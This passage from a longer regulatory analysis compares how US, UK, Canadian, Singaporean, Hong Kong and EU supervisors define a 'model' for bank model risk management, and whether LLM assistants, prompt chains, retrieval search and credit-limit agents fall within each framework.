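The exclusion of rule-based software settles a point that the agencies had called only "likely" in their 2021 statement on money laundering. A report of all wire transfers above a threshold is not a model if a compliance officer simply picked the threshold. It may be one if the bank set the threshold by statistical analysis of past cases, because the exclusion applies only where no statistical theory underpins the software's "design or use".

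None of this removes an LLM from the definition. A developer can instruct an LLM to follow rules, but the underlying network is still a product of statistical training. The agencies also kept the phrase "quantitative estimates" and again left it undefined. If they had stopped there, the dispute about whether generated text can be an estimate would have continued.

### Footnote 3

In the third footnote, attached to the definition, the agencies exclude generative and agentic AI models from the guidance because they consider them "novel and rapidly evolving." They say that a bank's own risk management and governance practices should guide its choice of controls for any tool, process or system the guidance does not cover. They also confirm that the guidance's principles apply to traditional statistical and quantitative models and to other AI models.

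The exclusion depends on a system's technology, not its output, so an LLM system is now excluded whether or not it meets the definition of a model. The agencies called these systems "models" while excluding them.

The exclusion lets a bank move a task outside the guidance by switching to a method it understands less well, which is awkward because the agencies themselves say that complexity increases a model's inherent risk. For example, a bank might grade small firms with a logistic regression, which is in scope, and then replace it with an LLM prompt that reads the same files and grades the same loans on the same scale.

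Novelty is also an odd reason for an exclusion with no end date. ChatGPT had been public for more than three years when the agencies wrote the footnote, and they did not say how they would decide that the technology was no longer novel.

Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, gave a fuller explanation in a speech ten days after the guidance came out, expressing personal views. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Financial System*, Bowman (2026) said that supervisors had over time stretched the old guidance "beyond its original purpose" and that technologies like AI may need a different approach. This is a better reason than newness because it concerns whether the old tests suit the new systems. Bowman also said that the revision "clarified" that the guidance does not cover generative AI. That fits poorly with what officials at all three agencies told the GAO the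 previous year, which was that the old guidance was relevant to AI depending on the facts.

Bowman described the new guidance as applying to traditional models and "basic AI applications", a narrower scope than the footnote's. A fraud detector built on a large neural network is not basic, but the footnote keeps it in scope because it neither generates content nor chooses its own steps. A bank should follow the footnote rather than one official's speech, because all three agencies adopted the footnote.

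The OCC's covering bulletin states the exclusion twice but leaves out the two sentences that follow it in the footnote. A manager who read only the bulletin would learn that generative AI is out of scope, but not that the bank should still decide how to control it.

### What counts as generative or agentic

Much now depends on two words that the agencies did not define. According to Sullivan & Cromwell, the agencies published the final guidance without first inviting comments, so banks had no formal chance to ask what the words meant.

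Other US texts offer some help in defining "generative". President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI described generative AI as models that imitate the structure and characteristics of their input data to produce synthetic content, such as text or images. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. In February 2026, two months before the new guidance, the Treasury published a lexicon of AI terms for the financial sector, developed with regulators and industry. The Treasury's *Treasury Releases Two New Resources to Guide AI Use* gives inconsistent terminology as one reason for the project. The bank agencies' guidance does not cite the lexicon, and the law firm ZwillGen points out that it is optional and does not control regulatory definitions or supervisory statements. ZwillGen does expect people to cite it as evidence of reasonable practice. A bank could sensibly borrow a definition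 from the lexicon, but could not claim that it settles the meaning of footnote 3.

*Agentic AI*, a page on the website of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, describes agentic AI as systems that act as autonomous agents able to make decisions independently, learn from interactions and adapt to changing environments. Applied strictly, this description gives strange results. The limit agent makes decisions, but its network stays the same from one customer to the next, so it wouldn't meet the learning requirement unless its developers added some form of memory. Meanwhile, a trading program that learns by trial and error how to split a large share order would fit every part of the description without containing an LLM. The guidance would then exclude the program, although it works by estimating how prices will react.

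In its November 2026 framework for examiners, the OCC confirmed, without explaining why, that the model risk principles apply to non-generative and non-agentic systems. It wrote that the framework is therefore "more applicable" to generative and agentic ones. Following an executive order, the framework uses "Super Intelligence" for what federal law calls artificial intelligence. It cites the statutory definition, which covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people set. That definition arguably covers both a default regression and a chatbot, so it cannot distinguish between them.

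The OCC also appended a lexicon of technical terms to its framework. But according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the OCC issued the framework alone, more than six months after the guidance, and the framework sets no expectations for banks. The lexicon can help examiners, but it can't settle the meaning of a footnote that three agencies wrote.

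One of the OCC's examples is a simple rules-based agent with authority to start transactions. Such an agent need not contain an LLM, which shows how loosely people use the word "agent". If authority to act were enough to make a system agentic, the word would cover a conventional program that raises a credit card limit whenever a default-prediction model's score passes a cutoff. The most consequential use of an ordinary credit model would then fall outside model risk guidance, which the agencies are unlikely to have wanted.

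The term "agentic" makes more sense for a system that chooses its own steps. The credit card program follows the same sequence every time, while the limit agent decides which records to look at before it acts. On this reading, the program's default model and its cutoff stay in scope, and the limit agent is excluded.

### Four hard cases

Even with workable definitions, some systems are hard to classify. Suppose a bank has an LLM read each borrower's file and answer only "pass" or "fail". The answer is a label, like a conventional classifier's output, but the LLM produces it by generating a token. The footnote's exclusion depends on the kind of AI and has no exception for short answers, so it probably covers this system.

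The developers could also stop the LLM from writing anything. They could read off the network's scores for the two tokens, say 2.0 for "pass" and 0.6 for "fail", and convert the difference into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−1.4)) ≈ 0.80

A bank could also replace the network's last layer, which scores every token in the vocabulary, with one that scores only two classes, and train it on the bank's past loans. The resulting system estimates whether a borrower will repay and can't write sentences. The bank would struggle to defend calling it generative, although nearly all of the network is the same one that output "pass" or "fail" in words.

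A rule based on what the deployed system can produce fits the agencies' reasons better than one that counts anything built on a generative network as generative, though the latter would be easy to apply. Bowman's concern was that new technology may need a different approach. A two-class classifier doesn't, because validators can test it on loans with known outcomes, as they would any credit model. The version that only reads off the two scores could count as generative or not, and a careful bank would treat it as a model.

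Embedding models, such as the one in the policy search, convert a passage into a list of numbers. They generate no content, so footnote 3 does not exclude them, even if developers built them from an LLM. Whether they meet the definition of a model depends on how they are used. In the policy search, the similarity scores merely select passages. But a bank might use the same network to compare customers' names with a government sanctions list. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers or more, but in a simplified example with two, a customer might get (0.6, 0.8) and a sanctioned company (0.8, 0.6). Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results gives a similarity of 0.96, where 1 is a perfect match. If staff investigate everything above 0.9, the score works as an estimate of whether the two names belong to the same party, and the system looks like a model.

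A conventional scorecard stays in scope even if an LLM wrote its code, because the scorecard runs without an LLM. The agencies excluded generative AI models, not everything people make with them. Validators would check the code and the choice of variables as usual. The case is harder if an agent refits the scorecard every month and picks the variables. Each month's scorecard is still a model, but the agencies see the developer's judgment as a main influence on whether a model's design is sound, and here that judgment comes from a system outside the guidance. A validator would have to examine the agent's choices without guidance on how to examine the agent.

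The last case is a default regression that uses figures an LLM has extracted from borrowers' accounts. Suppose the regression computes its score z from the ratio of debt to earnings, x:

z = −4 + 0.5x

The firm that the rating chain graded has a ratio of 3, so z is −2.5 and the default probability is 7.6%. If the LLM swaps two digits of the debt, as the rating chain might, the ratio becomes 5.25 and the probability rises to 20%, even though the regression works as its developers intended.

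When an LLM extracts the inputs to a regression, the regression is in scope and the LLM isn't. But the agencies list input quality among the factors that determine a model's inherent risk, and they include a critical assessment of inputs in model testing. A validator who approved the regression without testing the extraction would have missed the most likely source of error. The agencies made this link plainer in 2011, when they named an input component as part of every model, but it remains in the new text. Under this guidance, a bank will therefore have to test an LLM that feeds a model, but not one that does the whole job.

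### The four example systems under the 2026 text

The 2026 US definition excludes the assistant because it is generative. The exclusion applies whether or not a written summary can be an estimate, and even if a loan officer asks the assistant to "grade this borrower."

The rating chain is out of scope for the same reason. This is the largest change of the four, because the 2011 text clearly covered the chain. If the bank replaced the third call, which sets the grade, with a regression, the regression would be in scope and the extraction would again be relevant as its input.

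The policy search was probably not a model under the earlier definition, and it remains outside the 2026 definition. Footnote 3 excludes the LLM that writes the answers, and the search software only selects passages.

The definition excludes the limit agent because it is agentic AI, but still covers the default-probability model that the agent calls. The bank validated that model some years ago, before any agent existed that could act on its output without a loan officer, so it shouldn't assume that the old validation is enough. The agencies say that when a bank extends a model beyond its original application, sound practice involves considering further analysis of the new use.

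### Size and legal weight

The agencies wrote that the guidance may also be relevant to a bank below the $30 billion threshold if it has significant exposure to model risk, either because it has many complex models or because its business goes beyond traditional community banking.

Each agency described the guidance's scope a little differently to the banks it supervises. The OCC told its community banks that the guidance applies to all of them, subject to these limitations. The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) says the guidance generally does not apply to banks with $30 billion or less in assets unless they have significant exposure to model risk. The practical result should be the same.

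The FDIC had set its own threshold at $1 billion in 2017, while the other two agencies had none, according to Sullivan & Cromwell. The firm suggests that the new $30 billion figure comes from the OCC, which counts banks below that size as community banks. For a $12 billion bank with an ordinary loan book, the rating chain is outside the guidance both because the bank is below the threshold and because the chain uses generative AI. A regression in its place would usually be outside too, because of the bank's size.

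The guidance is not binding, even on banks above the threshold. Unlike the 2011 guidance, it says that non-compliance will not lead to supervisory criticism. The 2011 guidance also linked several provisions to "supervisory expectations", which left banks unsure how examiners would treat a departure. The FDIC's summary adds the word "alone", saying that non-compliance "alone" will not lead to criticism, which leaves room for an examiner to mention poor model management alongside a real problem. The footnote on violations of law and unsafe or unsound practices, in the text all three agencies share, has much the same effect.

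The GAO found that the 2011 guidance was a rule under the Congressional Review Act, but a document can be a rule under that act without creating any obligation for banks. The act requires agencies to send their rules to Congress, which can reject them, and it defines "rule" broadly enough to include much non-binding guidance. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article in American Banker, therefore reads too much into the finding when it concludes that the 2011 guidance carried full supervisory expectation regardless of its label.

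The statutory ban on unsafe or unsound practices covers everything a bank does, including its use of excluded systems, even though the exception for such practices refers to harm from poor management of "model risk". If the limit agent wrongly raised 2,000 credit lines by $25,000 each, the bank would have promised $50 million that it should not have. Whether that is serious enough for formal action depends on the size of the bank and how many customers draw on the money, not on whether the agent is a model.

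### Does the exclusion remove the duty to manage these systems?

Commentators disagree about how much the footnote removed. One view is that it took generative and agentic AI out of model risk management without providing a replacement framework. Pape (2026), in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, writes that federal agencies "spent the year putting agentic AI outside their guidance", while state attorneys general wanted Congress to do the opposite. The American Banker opinion article concedes that the old framework suited LLMs badly and was slowing careful deployment, but argues that removing it without a replacement is dangerous.

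The opposing view is that banks must still manage the risks of generative and agentic AI, and that the footnote changed only the source of that duty. Sullivan & Cromwell concludes that these tools are "not exempted" from risk management, because the general expectations for banks still cover them. Bowman similarly expects "other risk-management and governance practices" to support their adoption. A post on the community blog of FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, lists what still applies, including fair lending law, the rules on explaining adverse credit decisions, expectations about third parties, and state law. It argues that a generative system that decides on loans is no less regulated than before. However, the bank no longer has a single framework under which to defend the system.

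Evidence from examinations supports this second view. By June 2026, examiners had begun to ask about AI in routine examinations, according to *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (PYMNTS, 2026), which cites Reuters. By October, regulators were stepping up efforts to contain AI risks, six people familiar with the matter said (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount*, 2026). Patrick Harker, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, argued in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (2026) that examiners already have tools to check that these systems operate safely.

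Still, examiners can ask questions but cannot require much. The sentence in footnote 3 about the bank's own practices is part of a document that the agencies have promised not to enforce, so any duty has to come from law. Fair lending law would apply to the rating chain if its grades discriminated against some borrowers. Under the stricter test that the OCC and FDIC adopted in 2026, the ban on unsafe or unsound practices would apply only if the harm was material or likely to become so. In many cases, then, a bank could stop validating the rating chain and get slightly worse grades without breaking any rule except its own.

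That area may grow, as the OCC wrote in its May 2026 risk report that banks may consider using generative and agentic AI more for "material financial decisions", according to Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026). It also called appropriate governance "essential" and listed validation among the unsolved problems. In October the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee urged regulators to drop the policies that had raised the threshold for criticising banks, warning that those policies could obstruct oversight of AI-related risks (Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*).

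### The missing request for information

The agencies presented the exclusion as an issue they had yet to resolve. On the day the guidance was issued, the OCC wrote that the agencies planned to publish a request for information, a formal call for comments, "in the near future". It was to cover model risk management in general and banks' use of AI in particular, including generative and agentic AI. In that request, the agencies would have to ask banks the question from Bowman's speech: "What aspects of model risk management should apply to AI?"

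The OCC repeated the plan in May, and Goodwin took it as a signal that formal guidance would follow, although a request for information only collects views and does not commit the agencies to anything. By early December 2026, more than seven months after the first announcement, the agencies had not issued the request. The consultation open in November was on a separate proposal about how banks and credit unions should manage the risks of relying on outside companies. The Federal Reserve's *Agencies extend comment period for proposed third-party risk management guidance* (2026) announced that the three agencies and the National Credit Union Administration were giving the public more time to comment on that proposal.

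## Definitions that accept qualitative output: the UK, Canada and other jurisdictions

Both US definitions require a model to produce quantitative estimates. British and Canadian supervisors dropped that requirement, and neither excluded generative or agentic AI. The rating chain, which US guidance no longer covers, is a model in the UK today and will be one in Canada when a new guideline takes effect in May 2027. The assistant's written summaries probably met neither US definition, but it will also be a model in both countries, at least at the banks these texts cover.

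### The UK definition

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks for financial soundness, defines a model in its supervisory statement SS1/23, *Model risk management principles for banks*. The statement was published in 2023 and took effect in May 2024. It defines a model as a "quantitative method, system, or approach" that draws on theory, techniques and assumptions from statistics, economics, finance or mathematics to "process input data into output". The inputs can be qualitative or based on expert judgment, and the output can be "quantitative or qualitative".

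Except for the kind of output it covers, this definition is almost word for word the 2011 US one. The method still has to be quantitative, so a credit memo that a loan officer writes unaided is not a model's output, but the same memo written by an LLM is, because the LLM calculates every token with a statistical technique.

The 2011 US text led to different classifications for the loan officer's four prompts on one borrower's file. SS1/23 leads to the same classification for all four, because a page of prose, a copied figure, a "pass" and a 4 all count as output.

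The formal definition of a model in SS1/23, which the PRA told firms to adopt as the basis for their frameworks, doesn't limit qualitative output to forecasts. A bank that wanted to exclude summaries could find some support for a narrower reading in a background paragraph, which describes models as a subset of quantitative methods and their outputs as "estimates, forecasts, predictions, or projections". A summary of last year's accounts is none of these. On that reading, "qualitative" would cover only forecasts in words, such as "likely to default".

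Even if the bank won that argument, an LLM that only copies revenue figures from accounts would still need an accuracy test. The PRA says good practice includes testing that any quantitative method supporting business decisions is implemented and used correctly, whether or not it is a model.

For models, the PRA also asks firms to check that the output suits the decisions it supports and that the model's assumptions hold in that business context. Both checks make sense for prose output. For example, a validator could have an LLM summarize 100 borrower files that each contain one fact a lender must know, such as the departure of a major customer, and count the summaries that omit it. If 12 do, the bank can use that 12% omission rate to decide whether loan officers may rely on the summaries without reading the files.

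The PRA's summary page for *SS1/23* (2023) limits the principles to models that inform business decisions, including decisions about everyday banking operations. Speech recognition that turns a customer's spoken payment instruction into an amount would therefore be in scope. A spell-checker for emails generally would not, although the definition alone would cover it because its output is words and its method is statistical.

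### Rule-based methods, and which firms SS1/23 covers

Like the US agencies in 2026, the PRA does not count purely rule-based methods as models. However, it says banks should consider applying the relevant parts of their model risk framework to methods that are complex and materially affect business decisions. Simpler methods still need sound and clearly documented controls. The PRA explains that rule-based methods are becoming "vastly more complex and statistically orientated".

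Suppose a bank approves overdrafts with 250 non-statistical rules that staff have added over ten years. Each rule makes sense alone, but two of them together reject nearly every newly founded firm. A validator who tested the rules as a whole would probably find this. The PRA asks the bank only to consider such testing, so the bank could decline, but it would need a reason that its examiners found convincing. The limit agent's $25,000 cap is also a non-statistical rule. It is too simple to need validation, but the bank should document who can change it.

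SS1/23 applies to UK-incorporated banks and building societies, and to PRA-supervised investment firms, but only if they have permission to use internal models to calculate regulatory capital, the funds they must hold against losses. The PRA narrowed the policy to these firms in the final version, according to its *PS6/23* (2023). The policy excludes credit unions, insurers and UK branches of foreign banks, although the PRA invites the branches, and firms without internal model permission, to use the principles voluntarily.

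So two British lenders could license the same assistant for the same purpose, and the PRA would expect only one of them to put it in a model inventory. Permission to use an internal model for, say, mortgage capital is a reasonable sign that a bank is large and relies heavily on models, but it is unrelated to how much the bank relies on LLMs. Many smaller lenders could adopt generative AI quickly and still fall outside the scope of SS1/23, although separate PRA principles cover the models they use in stress tests. The PRA's *Appendices to LIAF01/26* (2026), a set of minor amendments from April 2026, clarified that meeting SS1/23 is not a condition for getting permission to use internal models, but left the definition unchanged.

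At the firms it covers, the PRA expects the board to approve the model risk policy and to appoint a senior manager who is accountable for the whole framework. If the assistant is listed in the inventory as a model, that manager is also accountable for how the bank manages it.

### What UK regulators have said about AI since 2025

In October 2025 the PRA discussed AI under SS1/23 with 21 firms, according to its notice of the meetings (2025). Its slides, *Model Risk Management AI and ML Roundtable* (2025), confirm that the principles apply to all types of model, including those that use AI. Much of their technical content is about conventional machine learning, such as a warning that popular methods for ranking a model's input variables can mislead when the variables are correlated. The slides do not mention generative AI or agents, or explain how to test output such as a summary.

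Some of the PRA's observations do apply to LLM systems. It said that banks were not monitoring AI models often enough, and that checking a self-adjusting model every six months might be too infrequent. Because performance can deteriorate abruptly, it suggested that banks prepare fallback models and, in extreme cases, "kill switches" that shut a model off. An LLM that a vendor updates without notice can change as quickly as a self-adjusting model.

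The fullest statement of British policy came on April 1, 2026, sixteen days before the US agencies published their exclusion, in a letter about AI in finance from two Bank of England deputy governors to government ministers. In *The Bank and PRA Response to HMT, DSIT and DBT on AI*, Sarah Breeden and Sam Woods (2026) called the model risk principles "technology-agnostic" and said that the PRA had deliberately included factors relevant to AI. They intended to build on the principles during 2026 and were keeping the technology-agnostic approach under review, including whether AI needed further "guardrails".

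American supervisors removed generative AI from their model risk guidance until they could work out what should apply to it, while British supervisors kept it in theirs and left open whether to add anything. The British approach leaves no gap in coverage, but banks have to adapt principles written mainly for statistical models. Banks seemed willing to do this. Breeden and Woods reported that most participants in three other roundtables in late 2025 did not yet see a need for detailed AI-specific rules.

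Officials have been less enthusiastic about the popular control of requiring a person to approve what an AI system does. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reports that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, suggested that overall accountability matters more. For example, a loan officer approves each of the limit agent's changes above $25,000, but nobody approves the thousands of smaller ones, so the bank needs someone who answers for those as well.

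The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how firms treat their customers, has approached AI separately from model risk. Its *AI in financial services* (2026), published in October, collects examples of good and poor practice from the FCA's supervision and AI testing programmes. *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), published in November, sets out the FCA's expectations for agentic AI products and also addresses technology providers and social media platforms. Many of those companies have no model inventory, so a rule that depended on one would not cover them.

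### The Canadian definition

Canada's federal supervisor of banks and insurers, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), defines a model in *Guideline E-23* as an "application of theoretical, empirical, judgmental assumptions or statistical techniques" that processes input data to generate results. The definition expressly includes AI and machine learning methods and does not use the word "quantitative". The previous version covered only models that produce quantitative estimates, according to the law firm Deeth Williams Wall, which dates the new text's release to September 11, 2025.

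OSFI also names three components: an input component, a processing component that "identifies relationships between inputs", and a result component that presents outputs in a useful and meaningful format. The 2011 US guidance has three similar components, but its reporting component translates estimates into business information. OSFI's result component can present any kind of output, such as a paragraph about a borrower's debts, which is useful and meaningful to a lender.

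The Canadian definition is also wider than the British one because the method need not be quantitative, and a "judgmental" assumption is enough. Suppose a credit committee decides that no firm should owe more than three times its annual earnings, and a spreadsheet flags every firm that does. Under the 2026 US text, the spreadsheet is deterministic rule-based software and not a model. In the UK it is a rule that needs documented controls. In Canada it is arguably a model, since it applies the committee's assumption to each firm's debt and earnings and returns a result. A spreadsheet that only adds up a borrower's three loans would still fall outside the Canadian definition because it applies no assumption.

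E-23 also covers more kinds of institution than SS1/23:

| | UK: SS1/23 | Canada: E-23 |
|---|---|---|
| In force | Since May 17, 2024 | From May 1, 2027 |
| Banks | Only with permission to use internal capital models | All federally regulated banks |
| Branches of foreign banks | Not covered | Covered |
| Insurers | Not covered | Covered, if federally regulated |
| Output | Quantitative or qualitative | "Results" |
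| Express mention of AI in the definition | No | Yes |

OSFI's 2017 guideline covered only deposit-taking institutions. Its 2023 draft would have added federally regulated pension plans, but OSFI left those plans out of the final version. The industry objected to the draft's twelve-month implementation period and asked for three years. OSFI set an effective date of May 2027, noting that many institutions had already begun the work.

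### The Canadian cover letter and ChatGPT

In the cover letter to *Guideline E-23*, Amar Munipalle reports that institutions complained the definition of "model" was too broad. OSFI replied that it had left the definition "intentionally broad".

They also asked whether OSFI would exempt low-risk uses of generative AI, such as summarising documents or drafting marketing emails with ChatGPT, from the requirements for high-risk models. OSFI did not offer an exemption, but answered that institutions can make "risk-intelligent decisions" when they rate a model, based on how they apply it. This implies that summarising a document with ChatGPT does use a model, since institutions only need to give model risk ratings to models. It also leaves institutions to decide whether the risk is low.

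OSFI said, in response to a question about generative AI, that its outcomes and principles do not vary with the type of algorithm. Its *Backgrounder* adds that the guideline does not prohibit any particular modelling approach. A Toronto bank that replaces its credit regression with an LLM prompt is therefore still subject to the same guideline, and the added complexity should raise the model's risk rating.

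Commenters also asked OSFI to limit some of the deployment requirements to models in constant use. OSFI refused and told institutions to pay special attention to models that staff run outside a "production environment", the controlled setting in which a bank runs its approved software. It said such a model may deserve a higher rating than expected because the usual controls may be missing. The prompt that a loan officer saved in the assistant to grade borrowers every week fits this description, since it had no developer, documentation or approval. By OSFI's reasoning, it is a riskier model than the same prompt inside a tested application.

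Autonomy is one of the factors in E-23's risk ratings, along with complexity, data reliability and effect on customers. OSFI also expects banks to monitor AI models for problems specific to autonomous decision-making. So the limit agent's freedom to choose its own steps, which takes it outside US guidance, is a reason for closer scrutiny in Canada.

### The four example systems under the UK and Canadian texts

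These verdicts assume that the hypothetical bank has UK permission to use internal capital models, and that E-23 is in force.

| System | UK | Canada |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant | A model, because its summaries inform lending decisions | A model, with a rating that depends on how much officers rely on it |
| The rating chain | A model | A model |
| The policy search | A model, probably in a low tier | A model, possibly with negligible risk |
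| The limit agent | A model, as is the default-probability model it calls | A model, with a higher rating for its autonomy |

The rating chain would clearly be a model in either country, even if it returned "strong" or "weak" instead of a number.

Whether the assistant counts as a model is less clear in the UK, because of the background paragraph about estimates and forecasts. It probably does when an officer relies on its summary to make a loan. It probably doesn't when an officer uses it only to tidy the grammar of an internal email, because that output informs no business decision. Since officers can use the same assistant both ways, the bank would do best to list it under its most consequential approved use.

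The policy search applies a statistical method to a question and returns a written answer that can affect a loan, so it meets both definitions. A bank might argue that the risk is negligible because officers can check the cited sections, but that depends on how often they do. If they check one answer in twenty, a wrong answer about short leases has a 95% chance of reaching the loan unchecked.

The limit agent fits the British definition because the new credit line is an output, whether the agent reports it to a person or writes it into the customer's account. The Canadian definition is slightly harder to apply because it includes a component that presents outputs to the business, and an agent that acts by itself may present nothing. But OSFI expects autonomous decision-making to become more common in models, so it would be odd to read that component as excluding the agent. A log of the agent's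 changes would probably satisfy the requirement.

### If everything is a model

A definition that covers ChatGPT summaries and a committee's rule of thumb could create excessive paperwork for a bank. Validators would spend their time on meeting notes and marketing emails, leaving less for the models that can do the bank serious harm. The industry made roughly this complaint to OSFI.

OSFI bases the work required on a model's risk rating rather than on the definition. Institutions must identify all their models, but only those with more than negligible risk go into the model inventory and through the full process of review, approval and monitoring. For the others, institutions keep a short record of each model's identifier, description, rating, owner, developer and origin. They also need a robust process for approving and tracking these exemptions.

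Suppose a bank surveys its departments and finds 1,000 tools that meet the Canadian definition, of which 200 carry real risk. A short record takes half an hour, and a full review takes 60 hours. Fully reviewing all 1,000 tools would take 60,000 hours. If the bank instead records and rates every tool but fully reviews only the 200 risky ones, it needs 500 hours for records and 12,000 for reviews, about a fifth as much time. The 800 trivial tools account for only 400 of those hours, so including them in the definition adds little work. But if staff wrongly rate one in twenty of the risky tools as negligible, ten tools that need a full review won't get one.

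The PRA has found errors of this kind. Its October 2025 slides described banks whose policies gave every AI model at least a medium complexity rating, but whose inventories listed some as low. The PRA did not say how many banks or models this involved, so the slides don't show how common such errors are. It found the mismatch by comparing the banks' policies with the inventories they had submitted. If those banks had decided that the systems were not models, there would have been no inventory entries to compare. The best argument for a broad definition is that a wrongly rated system still has a record that someone can correct.

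Individual ratings also tend to miss shared weaknesses. A bank might correctly rate each of thirty LLM tools as low-risk and still have all thirty go wrong on the same day when the vendor changes the LLM. The PRA made a similar point about banks that deploy the same AI technique across many portfolios or countries, noting that each model may look minor on its own but together they do not. The bank has to rate its dependence on the shared LLM, and a broad inventory at least lets it count the tools that rely on it.

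The rating criteria can push trivial LLM tools into a higher tier. Under SS1/23 a tier reflects both materiality and complexity, and the PRA says that complexity can depend on unstructured data and on how well people can explain the model. It also associates higher risk with results that are hard to reproduce. Nearly every LLM tool does badly on all three. A bank that sets a minimum rating for AI would put a program that summarises meeting notes in the same tier as a moderately important credit model. Tiering therefore spares trivial tools expensive treatment only if a bank lets low materiality outweigh high complexity. The Canadian guideline makes this easier because it has an explicit category for negligible risk.

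Broad scope does seem to cause problems in practice. The Bank of England's *Summary of AI Roundtables* (2026) reports that cautious risk teams and traditional validation methods were slowing the deployment of AI, and that firms wanted updated expectations about testing. Early AI experiments had also exposed gaps in how firms classify, list, monitor and validate models, according to a separate discussion that the consultancy Oliver Wyman (2025) held with model risk heads from ten banks and building societies. Both complaints are mainly about methods and capacity. A narrower definition would speed up deployment by letting banks skip the tests, without improving them.

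The objection about trivial tools is therefore mostly answerable, provided the bank keeps its ratings up to date. Ratings fail when a tool's use changes and nobody notices. If the bank rated the assistant for summaries and the officer then used it for weekly credit grades, the rating would not cover the new use. OSFI expects a new rating when a model's use changes materially, but somebody has to tell the people who assign the ratings.

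### Singapore and Hong Kong

Some supervisors write rules for AI use, so a bank doesn't have to decide first whether a system is a model. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) proposed such rules in November 2025 in its draft Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management, addressed to all financial institutions. Under the draft, which covers generative AI and AI agents, institutions would be expected to identify where they use AI, keep an inventory of it, and assess each use by its impact, complexity and how much they rely on it.

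The assistant and the limit agent would both go into such an inventory because they use AI, whatever their output. A hand-built formula for pricing bonds would not, although it is a model under every text discussed so far. MAS took comments on the draft until the end of January 2026. The final wording may differ, so a bank in Singapore should check which version is in force. In October 2026, *Hong Kong and Singapore step up AI push in financial services* (Cheng, 2026) described both cities as advancing their regulatory frameworks.

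Hong Kong is at an early stage with AI agents. On November 2, 2026, the chief executive of the Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA), the city's banking supervisor, spoke of a discussion paper on banks' use of agentic AI, according to Now Finance's *【金融科技周】陳茂波:金融機構需承擔AI代理監管責任* (2026). The paper would gather the industry's views on regulation but impose no duties. The HKMA also formed an expert group and began Project SAGE, a study of AI agents in shopping, corporate treasury and payments between machines. The study covers safeguards for an agent's identity and authority, according to EconoTimes' *Hong Kong Launches Project SAGE to Study AI Agents in Finance* (2026).

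The city's Financial Secretary said on the same day that AI agents can carry out tasks but that regulatory responsibility stays with the financial institution. *Banks need take accountability in using AI says HKMA* (2026), in The Standard, reported that an HKMA enforcement director had said earlier in the year that the authority would never accept a bank blaming a machine for a failure of internal controls. On this principle, the bank is responsible if the limit agent wrongly raises a credit line, whether or not the agent is a model.

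Contestability's *Making agentic banking decisions contestable*, by the graduate student Kerry Thornhill, responds to the *Discussion Paper on Agentic A.I. Governance in the Banking Sector*. The response proposes a practical test of whether customers can challenge an agent's decision, using a hypothetical loan application as the example. Validation does not test this, since an accurate model can still leave a rejected borrower with nobody to appeal to. Lai (2026), in *Hong Kong regulatory approach seen as supportive for agentic AI*, reports that the industry welcomed the discussion paper but that smaller banks could struggle with model governance. Rules on AI use don't make model risk management unnecessary, because somebody still has to test the agent.

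The HKMA also published a broader AI framework for banks in October 2026, built around accountability, resilience and trust, according to Compliance Week's *Hong Kong regulator sets accountability, resilience, trust rules for bank AI* (2026).

### The EU's two definitions

The European Union's AI Act (2024) applies across industries and defines an AI system separately from the network inside it. An "AI system" is a machine-based system that works with some degree of autonomy and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". The Act's examples of outputs are predictions, content, recommendations and decisions. A summary is content, a grade is a prediction and a changed credit line is a decision, so all four example systems qualify. Systems that run only on rules written by people do not qualify, according to the Act's recitals, the explanatory notes that precede its articles.

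A "general-purpose AI model" is one that displays "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many other systems. The EU uses "model" here as developers do. Under the recitals, a model is not an AI system by itself and needs further components, such as a user interface, to become part of one.

The two definitions place duties on different companies. Those for general-purpose models fall on the provider, which for the assistant is normally the vendor, not the bank. Those for AI systems depend mainly on what the system is for. The strictest duties a lender is likely to face apply to "high-risk" uses, which include evaluating the creditworthiness of natural persons (people, as opposed to companies). Providers of high-risk systems must manage the systems' risks, keep records and allow for human oversight.

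The Act's definitions have applied since February 2, 2025, and its duties for general-purpose models since August 2, 2025, although providers have until August 2027 to bring older models into line. The high-risk duties were originally due in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them, and those for credit assessment now begin on December 2, 2027 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

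The rating chain and the limit agent assess small businesses, so if every borrower is a company, neither is high-risk under the credit provision. But many small businesses are sole traders, who are natural persons in law. If the bank also intends the rating chain for sole traders, the chain becomes a high-risk system, even if its prompts, LLM and 1-to-10 scale stay the same.

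## Prompt chains and retrieval systems: which part is the model

EU law distinguishes a general-purpose network from the systems that companies build around it. The model risk texts don't make this distinction, so a bank that accepts that the rating chain is a model still has to decide what to enter in its inventory, and validators will then test what it enters. The bank could list the LLM, each of the three LLM calls, the whole chain, or the chain as the lending department uses it. In the United States, where the guidance no longer covers the chain, a bank faces this choice only under its own policies.

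### Four things a bank could list

| Inventory entry | What a validator examines | What the validator can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The base LLM | Benchmark results, the vendor's documents, known weaknesses | The bank's own prompts, documents and borrowers |
| One call with its prompt | Accuracy of that step on inputs with known answers | Mistakes from earlier steps, and steps that don't fit together |
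| The whole pipeline | Final grades or answers, and what passes between steps | Whether the output is good enough for a particular decision |
| The pipeline in one use | The same, on the cases that arise in that use | Weaknesses it shares with the bank's other systems |

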